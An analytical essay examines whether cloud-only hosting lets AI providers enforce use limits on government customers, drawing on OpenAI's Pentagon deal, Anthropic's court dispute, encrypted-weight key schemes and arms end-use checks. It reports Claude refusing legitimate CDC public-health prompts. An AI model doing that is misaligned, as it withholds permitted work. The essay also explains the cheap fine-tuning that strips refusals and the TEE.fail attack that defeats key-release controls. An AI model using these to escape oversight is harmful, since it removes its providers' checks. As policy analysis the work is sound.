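# Whether cloud-only access lets AI providers enforce use restrictions on government customers

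## What cloud-only access is supposed to give an AI provider

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reached a contract with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) for work on classified military networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, OpenAI said it would not allow three uses of its models, which it called red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions of the "social credit" kind. OpenAI expected these limits to hold because the models would run only in the cloud, meaning in data centres that military users reach over a network, and because OpenAI itself would run the safety systems around them.

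This is the most explicit public version of a more general claim that an AI company can hold even a powerful government to limits on use as long as the model stays on infrastructure the company controls. With that control, a company could accept military customers without simply trusting them to follow the limits.

OpenAI describes an architecture with four parts. Deployment is cloud-only, which excludes "edge" devices, meaning machines in the field such as drones. OpenAI runs the safety stack, the filters and monitoring that surround a model, and keeps "full discretion" over it. The stack includes classifiers, programs that score requests or answers for signs of forbidden use, which OpenAI can update after deployment. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also stay "in the loop". The company wrote that this architecture would let it "independently verify that these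 red lines are not crossed". It made a stronger claim in the questions and answers further down. Asked whether the department could use the models for mass surveillance or to power autonomous weapons, OpenAI said it was "confident that this cannot happen".

Outsiders can check little of this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands. It also has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the comparison means little.

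The design was not new, either, although OpenAI contrasted it with the practice of other labs, which it said had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI's rival Anthropic already had a model, Claude Gov, on classified networks. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi, citing public and private sources, described a safety stack for that model: it refused some requests, classifiers could block a request or flag it for later analysis, and Anthropic engineers helped on site. thezvi could not establish whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed all this or the Pentagon merely tolerated it. By the same account, the arrangement was never really tested, because Anthropic objected to no use and nobody complained of a wrongful refusal.

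### Weights and hosted models

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to stop refusing requests, and a company that publishes its weights cannot recall them.

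A customer of a hosted model gets no copy of its weights. When an analyst types a question into an application, the application sends the text over a network to a server in a data centre. A classifier may score the request there and block it. Otherwise, the model computes an answer, which a classifier may also score before the server sends it back to the analyst's screen. Every exchange passes through the machines that hold the weights, so whoever runs those machines can record it, refuse it or close the account.

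"Cloud-only" describes how the customer reaches the model, but a company other than the one that trained the model may operate the data centre. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

A use restriction is any limit on what the customer may do with the model. It can be a contract clause, a usage policy or a technical barrier, and OpenAI treats the place where the model runs as a technical barrier. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, because the weapon must decide in real time and an enemy could cut its link to a data centre. OpenAI supplies no model for use on board, so it concludes that its models cannot power such a weapon. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* gives the objection that drones of the kind now flying in Ukraine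 often carry a small vision model on a cheap computer to identify targets in a split second, and leave everything else to the cloud. Transformer also relays reporting that Anthropic sees a gradient between running a model in the cloud and running it on the device. The objection seems right, though limited. Cloud-only deployment keeps OpenAI's model out of the weapon itself, but the model could still do much of the work that leads up to a strike.

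### Structured access

The case for cloud-only access is several years old and began with worries about spammers more than about states. In June 2020 OpenAI started selling access to its GPT-3 models through a text-in, text-out interface. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would pay for research, few besides big companies could run such large models, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. A company can narrow or end access to a hosted model that turns out to be harmful, but it cannot do so once it has released the model openly. OpenAI promised to terminate access for uses such as harassment and spam.

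*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice and set out a theory of it. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, meant to prevent the user from doing harm with the system or escaping the restrictions by modifying or copying it. The developer must therefore control who may use the system and for what, and must also control modification and reproduction, because a user who can retrain the model can remove the restrictions. Shevlane's central observation is that a model is both information and a tool. Withholding part of the information can't limit a user to certain uses, because the user knows either too little to run the model at all or enough to run it for any purpose. The developer can set such limits by lending out the model as a tool, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. A developer that hosts its model can watch how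 people use it, block those who break the rules, and change the rules later. If a copy runs on the user's own hardware, the developer has no direct way to monitor its use.

That chapter treats governments mostly as regulators who might set the terms of access. It discusses them as possible users in one example near the end, where Shevlane suggests that developers could deny access to governments that want AI for political repression. This example concerns whether to serve a government at all. The 2022 theory does not explain how to hold a government to limits after agreeing to serve it, which is harder.

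A customer refused by a provider can also turn to openly downloadable models, which now trail the best proprietary ones "by only several months", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

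### When the customer is a state

A sovereign customer is a state, or part of one such as a defence ministry, that buys access and can also make law, interpret it or use force. A bank that breaks its software supplier's terms will answer for it in courts it does not run, under laws it did not write. A defence ministry's position differs in ways that affect nearly every part of OpenAI's description.

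A government can change the laws that limit its use of AI. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the relevant laws as they stood at signing. The power to interpret existing law may matter more, because a government can use it quickly and in secret. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* describes how the National Security Agency came to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The law allowed the government to obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and the government told a secret court that everybody's phone records qualified. In March 2013 the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate hearing that the agency did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. The public learned otherwise three months later, from documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden. Until then, a supplier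 that had forbidden unlawful surveillance would have struggled to find out about the collection, let alone question whether it was lawful.

This secrecy extends to the AI contracts. US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks but had told Congress almost nothing about the terms, except that they permit all "lawful operational use". Suppliers do not always know how their tools are used, either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept. OpenAI's agreement excludes some of the most secret work. It does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI official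 said it also excludes intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs covert action.

A state can also punish or compel its supplier. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that the US government may end a contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work, and that a contractor in a dispute must typically keep performing and seek compensation later. The Pentagon used a cruder method against Anthropic, declaring it a "supply chain risk" for refusing to drop two restrictions, hours before OpenAI announced its deal.

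### Three ways to enforce a restriction

A provider can prevent a forbidden use with a classifier that stops the request or a model that declines to answer. If the use isn't blocked, the provider can still deter it by threatening to end the service, or punish the customer afterwards by terminating the contract, suing or going public.

Deterrence and punishment are easy to confuse because both can involve ending the service. A provider can deter a prohibited use by threatening to end the service, and the threat succeeds if the provider never has to carry it out. If the provider ends the service as punishment, the surveillance or strike has already taken place.

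OpenAI's case relies heavily on blocking prohibited uses. Its only statement about what would follow a breach was that it could terminate, "as with any contract", and that it did not expect to need to. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, thinks OpenAI is right to emphasize blocking, because the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper. It could stop the conduct when it matters, while a contractor's legal remedies arrive months or years later.

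### The argument in six premises

Put as an argument, the claim that cloud-only access lets a provider enforce its restrictions on a government has six premises.

1. **Custody.** The provider controls the running model, including the filters around it and the list of who may use it.
2. **Sight.** The provider can recognise a breach when one occurs.
3. **Entitlement.** Contract and law let the provider judge that a use is forbidden, and act on that judgement.
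4. **Cut-off.** The provider can stop the service soon enough to matter.
5. **Dependence.** The customer would lose more if the service ended than it loses by complying.
6. **Resolve.** The provider can withstand retaliation, and nobody can compel it to carry on.

Few restrictions need all of these at once. What a provider needs depends on how it means to enforce them.

| Premise | Blocking | Deterrence | Punishment afterwards |
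|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Needed | Needed | Only if the penalty is loss of service |
| Sight | Needed at the moment of the request | Needed, and the customer must expect it | Needed, but can come late |
| Entitlement | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Cut-off | Not needed | Needed | Only if the penalty is loss of service, and speed matters less |
| Dependence | Not needed | Needed | Not needed to impose a penalty, only to make loss of service hurt |
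| Resolve | Needed | Needed | Needed |

A provider can block a forbidden use without threatening to cut the customer off, even if the customer has many other suppliers. But the block applies only to that provider's model. The customer may still use another one, and Understanding AI judges that downloadable models are already good enough for many surveillance tasks. A successful block therefore keeps the provider from contributing to the forbidden use, but may or may not protect the people the restriction was meant to protect.

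Blocking also depends more on what the provider can see than the other methods do, because the classifier has to decide during the exchange, using only the text of that exchange. A surveillance programme would naturally divide its work among many copies of a model, and as Understanding AI observes, each copy might have too little context to detect the programme.

Resolve belongs on the list because a customer that dislikes a block will ask the provider to remove it. The Pentagon appears to have done this before the classified deal was signed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a clause in the released papers called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause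 was in the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. If OpenAI's account is correct, this is modest evidence in the company's favour, because it refused the customer's request for a weaker block and still kept the contract.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described the company's position less firmly. In remarks to staff that Tillipman quotes, Altman hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted. On this view, a provider can block a use even when the customer does not depend on its models, but will find it harder to keep the block in place if the customer can easily switch to a competitor.

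Punishing a breach requires the least technical capability. A provider that learns of the breach from a newspaper a year later can still sue, even if it controls no servers. By then the forbidden use has already happened, and the remedy is usually money.

Deterrence needs all six premises because it depends on what the customer expects. Suppose *G* is the value of the forbidden use to the customer, *L* is what it would lose if the service were cut off, and *p* is its estimate of the chance that the provider would notice the breach and actually cut off the service. The threat deters only if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. The customer's dependence on the service determines *L*. The other five premises together determine *p*, so a weakness in any of them lowers it. For illustration, if each of the five had an independent 80% chance of holding, *p* would be about one third, and the threat would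 deter only if the customer stood to lose more than about three times what it would gain.

The size of the loss, *L*, and the chance of a cut-off, *p*, are also connected. A customer that depends heavily on a model has more to lose from a cut-off, so it has more reason to use the force of law to prevent one. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to rely on Claude so much that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A higher *L* can therefore lower *p*, and the more a government depends on the service, the less likely it may be to believe that it could lose it.

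## Where the model runs and who can change it

OpenAI argues that it keeps control of its models because they stay in the cloud. The custody premise requires this control, which covers at least four separate abilities: holding the weights, reading the requests, changing the model or the filters around it, and switching it off. A provider that sells directly to a small business usually has all four. In government work, a cloud company and a contractor often stand between the provider and the analyst using the model, and the four abilities are divided among different organizations.

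### Six places a model can run

The table shows who usually controls what, starting with the arrangement that leaves the provider the most control. "Host" means the company that operates the data centre. A contract can differ from any of these entries.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Who can read requests | Who can update the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own cloud | Provider | Provider | Provider, at any time | Provider |
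| Another company's commercial cloud | Host, under licence | Customer and host; the provider only if the host passes requests on | Host, with new versions from the provider | Host; the provider only through the host |
| Government cloud region | Host, in separate data centres | Customer and vetted host staff | Host, within what the government has approved | Host or customer |
| Classified air-gapped cloud | Host, on a network with no internet connection | Customer and host staff with clearances | Host, after government testing | Host or customer |
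| On-premise machines | Customer | Customer | Customer, by installing a new version | Customer; the provider only if it controls a key |
| Edge device | Whoever has the device | Operator | Operator | Operator |

A provider that serves a model from its own cloud really can turn it off. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic shut down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released little more than a week earlier, after the Trump administration put export controls on them, as Masnick (2026) recounts on the site Techdirt. Here the state was restraining the provider, so the episode is no precedent for enforcement against a government, but the switch plainly works. ("Own cloud" is a loose term, since the big AI companies rent much of their computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. What matters is that the provider's staff run the software on the rented machines.)

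The first two rows are both "cloud" and look similar to a customer, but the sharpest drop in the provider's control is between them. In the second row, a provider's model is sold through another company's service, such as Amazon's Bedrock. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon copies each model into accounts that its own staff operate, where the company that made the model can't see customers' prompts or the answers. This benefits customers' privacy, as Amazon says, but it also means that a provider can give up direct control of a running model for ordinary commercial reasons, even when no government or classified work is involved.

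A government region is a group of data centres that a cloud company reserves for public bodies and staffs with people who meet the government's rules. The division of control is almost the same as in the commercial cloud, except that security reviewers must approve the service before officials use it. An air-gapped cloud has no connection to the internet, so the provider can't send the model a command or receive a log from it. New software arrives on physical media or through a guarded transfer point, and someone with a security clearance installs it.

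### Claude Gov on other companies' machines

The best public evidence on who controls a deployed model comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the company's power over its deployed models was disputed in court. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk partly because, it argued, the company could interfere with Claude during a military operation.

Anthropic had reached classified networks through other firms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces its head start partly to a 2013 partnership between the intelligence agencies and Amazon, which made it possible to put classified material in Amazon's cloud. In late 2024, according to Scientific American, Anthropic made Claude available on data-analysis contractor Palantir's platform, at security levels up to "secret". From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, through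 partner platforms. Anthropic trained the model, a cloud company ran it, and a contractor could build it into analysts' software.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in a four-page memorandum in March 2026 that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a war. He also warned of hidden backdoors. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's file showing a technical means by which Anthropic could disable or alter the model. Anthropic presented evidence that its role ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, after which it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what the military typed into it. The government offered nothing to rebut this evidence, and by August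 2026 it had backed away from the claim about backdoor access.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had a much more limited monitor, which gave each prompt a risk score and recorded it. Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitor could not block a request or change what the model did. This doesn't fit thezvi's account of classifiers that could block or flag a request. The sworn evidence deserves more weight, since the government could have contradicted it from knowledge of its own systems.

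Anthropic also could not secretly change the model after delivery. A conventional software company can send out a patch, but Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. The cloud company and the Pentagon then test the replacement before anyone uses it operationally. They give it prompts that mimic real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules* quotes at length the testimony of Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who compared the model to a cake that a chef cannot alter once it is served. If the diner wants a different recipe, the chef must bake another. A deployed model's weights also stay as they were on the day of delivery, however many people use it. This answers the concern in Michael's memorandum that Claude might "drift", or degrade as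 Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington, states that the company could influence the Pentagon's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment". It describes the usage policy, which contained the two restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, as just a contractual limitation.

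Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down its power over the deployed model, because a company with no access to a model can hardly sabotage it. OpenAI was announcing its own contract to a worried public and worried staff, so it had an incentive to emphasize its power. But the government had the motive and the means to expose any exaggeration by Anthropic and did not, so the finding looks solid for this deployment. Other classified deployments need not work the same way. Anthropic's lawyers limited the claim to "existing arrangements", and a provider could negotiate for more control.

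The cloud host did have custody of Claude Gov, since the model ran on its machines, but Anthropic had set the restrictions. Anthropic could in principle have asked the host to stop serving the model, as any licensor could. But a cloud company that earns much more from its government business than from one model would have little reason to agree, and the Pentagon could order it to keep serving the model.

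### What training leaves behind

Training gives a developer one kind of control that needs no connection to the model. The developer rewards the model for declining some requests and answering others, and the training process adjusts the weights accordingly. Any copy of the weights keeps this behaviour, so the model will decline the same sort of request in an air-gapped data centre as on the developer's own servers, without anyone at the company knowing.

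In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*, the fix was to give the CDC a version with fewer guardrails. The district court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix.

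The incident supports the custody premise in one respect. A limit that Anthropic had built in blocked a federal agency, which needed the company's help to get past it. But the limit blocked people whose job is disease control, and nobody at Anthropic had decided that it should. The published findings also don't show whether the refusal came from the model's training, which would have carried over to Claude Gov's platform, or from one of the commercial safeguards around the model, which would not have.

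Judges have still taken trained-in limits seriously. The appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic in September 2026. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, told Anthropic's side to forget about the kill switch. "The model is unpredictable," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic therefore remained under suspicion even after losing access to the deployed model, because the model still reflected its training choices.

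Trained behaviour is a weak way to enforce a use restriction. The model has only the text it is given, so a request to sort ten thousand location records by movement pattern reads the same whether the records belong to foreign soldiers or to residents of Ohio. The district court, relying on Anthropic's own evidence, found the company "incapable of enforcing" its usage policy by technical means.

The customer can also choose which trained refusals it accepts. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial model might refuse to handle, so it had already loosened the trained limits for this customer. And because the government tests each version before adopting it, it can reject one that refuses too much and keep using the old one. A customer that holds the weights can instead retrain the model to refuse less, which can take little data or money. In *Fine-tuning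 Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own customisation service to retrain GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with most of the harmful requests it had previously refused.

### What is public about OpenAI's classified network

OpenAI says it runs the safety stack for the Pentagon and can update the classifiers. If so, it has control that Anthropic lacked. Dario Amodei didn't believe it, and called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in March 2026. He wrote the memo while upset about losing the contract to a rival, so it is weak evidence by itself.

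OpenAI did not name a host in its announcement. Microsoft had already run OpenAI models on an isolated government cloud for almost two years, so there was a way to use them for classified work, but it is a guess that the Pentagon contract uses that cloud. OpenAI also did not say who has administrator rights on the machines, or whether the Pentagon must approve classifier changes before they take effect. The redacted section on "System Oversight" may cover these points.

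If a classified network has no connection to OpenAI's offices, OpenAI cannot run anything on it remotely. It can run its safety stack only through cleared employees working inside the network, which is presumably why the company emphasizes its cleared engineers. A new classifier would have to enter the network as a file, and the Pentagon would probably inspect it first, because a classifier is a trained model that can block military requests and the Pentagon already tests every new version of Claude before use.

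If this is roughly right, OpenAI's control over its model depends more on its staff than on the cloud. An on-site engineer with the right permissions could read a log, tighten a filter or stop the service, none of which Anthropic could do to Claude Gov from outside. But the government grants the clearances, which took 18 months of vetting for Anthropic's facility, and it can also revoke staff access to the site. OpenAI would then lose its on-site control while the model kept running.

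### Weights on government machines

The cloud-only limit also applies to just one contract, not to the whole industry or even to all of OpenAI's work. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Scientists at Los Alamos and its sister laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share it. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later in 2025. The laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy, so the deal with the Pentagon doesn't cover it. The case shows that OpenAI will put a leading model on a government's own machine if the customer is important enough. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has published what technical control, if any, the company kept.

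Microsoft's isolated service is older. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company had put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies after 18 months of work. The model could read files but did not learn from them, and about 10,000 people could in theory get access once the agencies had tested and accredited it. In April 2025 Microsoft said that its OpenAI service was approved for every US classification level, including top secret. Microsoft hosts the model and OpenAI provides it, so the arrangement is more like Claude Gov's than the one OpenAI described for the Pentagon. The dates cast some doubt on Scientific American's claim that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems, because the claim holds only if one excludes Microsoft's service, which was live but still awaiting accreditation.

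Google sells the isolated arrangement as a standard product. Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped runs Google's software on one or more server racks in the customer's own building and never needs to contact Google. The customer can have Google, a partner firm or its own staff operate the system. Google made its Gemini models generally available on it in August 2025, when the product was already approved for US secret and top-secret work. NATO's communications agency signed a contract for it in November 2025.

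Providers have the least control over open-weight models, which anybody can download. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, points to one military use. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that a Pentagon trial for building drone swarms used OpenAI's open models to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. An OpenAI spokesperson said the use would have to comply with the company's usage policy, but the company has no technical way to check. When it released these models in August 2025, it advertised that the smaller one could run on edge devices with 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a decent laptop has.

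Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to China's military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, although Meta's terms at the time forbade military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do nothing more about it.

### Encrypted weights and released keys

There is a technical idea that might give a provider back some control over a model on somebody else's machine. The provider delivers the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key, so the customer has a very large file that it cannot use on its own. The scheme depends on processors that can seal off part of their memory even from the owner of the computer, a feature known as confidential computing. Recent Intel and AMD processors have it, and so do Nvidia's AI chips. It would work like this:

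1. The provider encrypts the weights and ships them to the customer, together with the approved software for running them. That software can include a classifier.
2. The customer starts the software inside the sealed part of the machine. The processor computes a fingerprint of exactly what it has loaded, and a change to a single line of code would change the fingerprint.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
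4. The provider's key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches an approved version.
5. If both checks pass, the server sends the key, locked so that only the sealed memory can open it. The machine decrypts the weights there and begins to answer requests.
6. The key comes with an expiry date. To carry on after that date, the machine has to ask again, and the provider can decline.

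The provider would know that its classifier was running without seeing any prompts, because a version of the software without the classifier would have the wrong fingerprint and would not receive a key. The provider could also end the service. This might be the least intrusive form of custody available for a customer with secrets to protect.

A shorter expiry date lets the provider cut off a customer sooner but makes the model less reliable. If each key lasts 30 days and the provider discovers a breach at a random moment, the model will run for another 15 days on average, by which time a surveillance programme may have finished its work. If each key lasts an hour, the provider can act quickly, but any failure of the link for more than an hour shuts the model down, possibly during a battle. An air-gapped network has no link, so somebody has to carry the keys in, which will encourage long expiry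 dates. The sealed software also needs a reliable clock to enforce the expiry date, and the customer owns the building, the power supply and the network from which a computer normally gets the time.

A state is also an especially difficult opponent for this kind of hardware. Chip makers design the protection mainly against dishonest software and remote intruders, and mostly exclude attackers with prolonged physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which taps the wires between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They recovered the secret that an Intel chip uses to sign its fingerprints. Anyone holding that secret can forge the report in step 3 and have the key delivered to an unsealed machine. A customer who did this would have the unencrypted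 weights permanently. A government might not even need a physical attack, since it can put legal pressure on the chip maker.

The political obstacle may be harder to overcome than the engineering. A key that the provider can withhold is a kill switch, which the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having. A good part of Anthropic's defence before Judge Lin was that it had none. A provider that insisted on controlling the keys could no longer make that defence, because it would be able to stop the model. Some defence ministries might accept that, most likely smaller ones with no domestic supplier. The US Department of War, which wanted a contractual restriction removed, probably would not.

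### The cloud and the edge

OpenAI's claim that its models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon rests entirely on keeping them off the weapon itself.

Anthropic reportedly rejected a proposal, during its talks with the Pentagon, to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. Claude would have pulled together intelligence before an operation but made no decisions to kill, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, which cites a report in The Atlantic. Anthropic reportedly answered that the difference between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can now work in mesh networks, relaying data for one another and connecting back to a data centre. The military wants as much of that connection as it can get, because the strongest models run in data centres. One aim of the Pentagon's main cloud programme, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, is to move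 computing closer to the fighting. The Atlantic's source said that if a model on a server in Virginia is making battlefield decisions, its distance from the battlefield makes little ethical difference.

To test the two positions, suppose thirty drones are flying over a stretch of front. Each carries a camera and a small vision program, and sends back pictures and its position. A large model in a data centre compares the pictures with other intelligence, picks out the vehicles it classifies as hostile, ranks them, and assigns a drone to each. This work can tolerate a delay of several seconds, so even a slow satellite link is enough. Each assigned drone then flies to its target and uses its own program to stay locked on in the last moments, when jamming is most likely.

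The second half of this example already exists. Transformer describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can complete an attack by itself, including the final strike, once a human has selected the target. In the example, the model in the data centre would select the target instead. Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The thirty drones and the data centre together would meet that definition, even though the large model runs only in the data centre.

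So Anthropic has the stronger argument. OpenAI treats the weapon as the object that explodes, but the decision its red line is supposed to govern can be made far from that object. The contract's wording may even allow this. Shoker, who saw several rewrites of the company's usage policy from the inside, notes that the contract forbids using OpenAI's technology to "direct" autonomous weapons, and expects the company to accept a role for its models somewhere within such a system. The open-weight models in the drone-swarm trial also show that OpenAI has released a model that can run on edge devices, though not under this contract.

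OpenAI's cloud-only restriction still keeps its best models out of weapons that must work without a connection, such as one meant to hunt alone for hours behind enemy lines. Commanders would most want full autonomy in those conditions. If the enemy jams the link before the data centre has assigned targets, the thirty drones in the example have nothing to attack. The restriction also means that each targeting request in the example would pass through a data centre, where a filter could in principle stop it, which no filter could do on a captured or disconnected drone. It is much less certain that the filter would recognise the request. Transformer relays that a source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed the decision before the strike.

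## Whether the provider can see how a government uses the model

A provider can enforce a use restriction only if it can detect violations. OpenAI expects its classifiers and staff with security clearances to reveal any breach of its Pentagon contract. Governments that export weapons and sensitive technology have a similar problem, because they need to know whether a buyer in another country, often itself a state, is keeping its promise to use the goods only in certain ways. They usually rely on end-use checks, which are inspections to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as promised. US auditors have published a good deal about how well these checks work, so they are a useful baseline for judging what cloud monitoring adds.

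### Three American inspection programmes

| Programme | What it covers | Who inspects | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern (State Department) | Weapons and military services that companies sell abroad under licence | Mostly embassy staff | More than 390 checks begun in fiscal year 2025, in 82 countries |
| Golden Sentry (Defense Department) | Weapons and services that pass from government to government | Defence officials at US embassies | At least one routine check a quarter, plus yearly inventories of the most sensitive items |
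| Commerce Department end-use checks | "Dual-use" goods with civilian and military uses, and less sensitive military items | Mostly Commerce's own officers abroad | 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, in 73 countries |

The Commerce figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. The bureau, which runs the department's export controls, did 54 of those checks before the goods shipped and the other 1,786 afterwards. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky deliveries, and an export control officer then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as promised. The specialist recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means something is wrong, such as goods diverted to somebody else. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps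 because the company refused entry or nobody could find it.

The State Department rated 27% of the 350 or so Blue Lantern cases it closed in fiscal 2025 unfavourable, down from more than a third the year before, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to pick deals for checking, so the figure doesn't show what share of all buyers cheat. The most common cause of an unfavourable rating was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases, where the department learned mainly that somebody did not want to answer its questions. Poor storage accounted for only five.

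Golden Sentry is the closest parallel to an AI company serving a defence ministry, because the buyer is a government. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, describes how it runs. The embassy officials who manage arms transfers also monitor them, and they can make routine checks during other business. On one visit they watched mechanics service American helicopters and filled in a form afterwards. Another official noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the army had passed them to an unauthorised unit. Sensitive items such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices get "enhanced" monitoring, with a yearly inspection of the storage site and an inventory by serial number. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if one was broken, looked at the missile for signs of tampering.

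These checks do not show what a missile is used for. GAO found in 2022 that the programme's activities were not designed to detect a partner using weapons for unauthorised purposes, and two years later Pentagon officials were still working with the State Department on a study of the question. An inventory can establish that an army still has its missiles, and perhaps that nobody has opened them, but nearly all the restrictions in AI contracts concern what the model is used for. Knowing that the Pentagon has OpenAI's service does not show whether it is following those restrictions.

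The officials often depend on others to tell them about misuse. By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations of arms agreements. It had learned of 15 from the buyers and 12 from news or social media, much as Microsoft learned from journalists how Israel's Unit 8200 was using its Azure cloud. Even a serious report might not lead to action. In March 2025 GAO asked the responsible State Department official about the alleged transfer of an American military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, which had been reported five years earlier. The official could not recall it. GAO also picked 12 incidents in 12 countries for closer study and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation. A buyer that knew this would have little reason to expect consequences for a breach, even if it was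 detected.

### Inspections in Ukraine, Israel and China

War makes even counting the weapons difficult. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the US embassy in Kyiv closed just as thousands of sensitive weapons began to arrive. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that in June 2023 inventories were overdue for 59% of the closely monitored equipment by value, about $1 billion out of $1.7 billion.

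By May 2024 the overdue share had fallen to 12%, worth about $200 million, even though Ukraine had received many more weapons. The inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) attributes the change partly to better American procedures and partly to self-reporting by Ukraine. In 2022 the Pentagon had changed its rules to let partners in war zones do their own inventories, some with bar-code scanners, and send in the results. Most of the remaining gaps involved weapons that had come through other countries, and 30% of those weapons had no inventory data.

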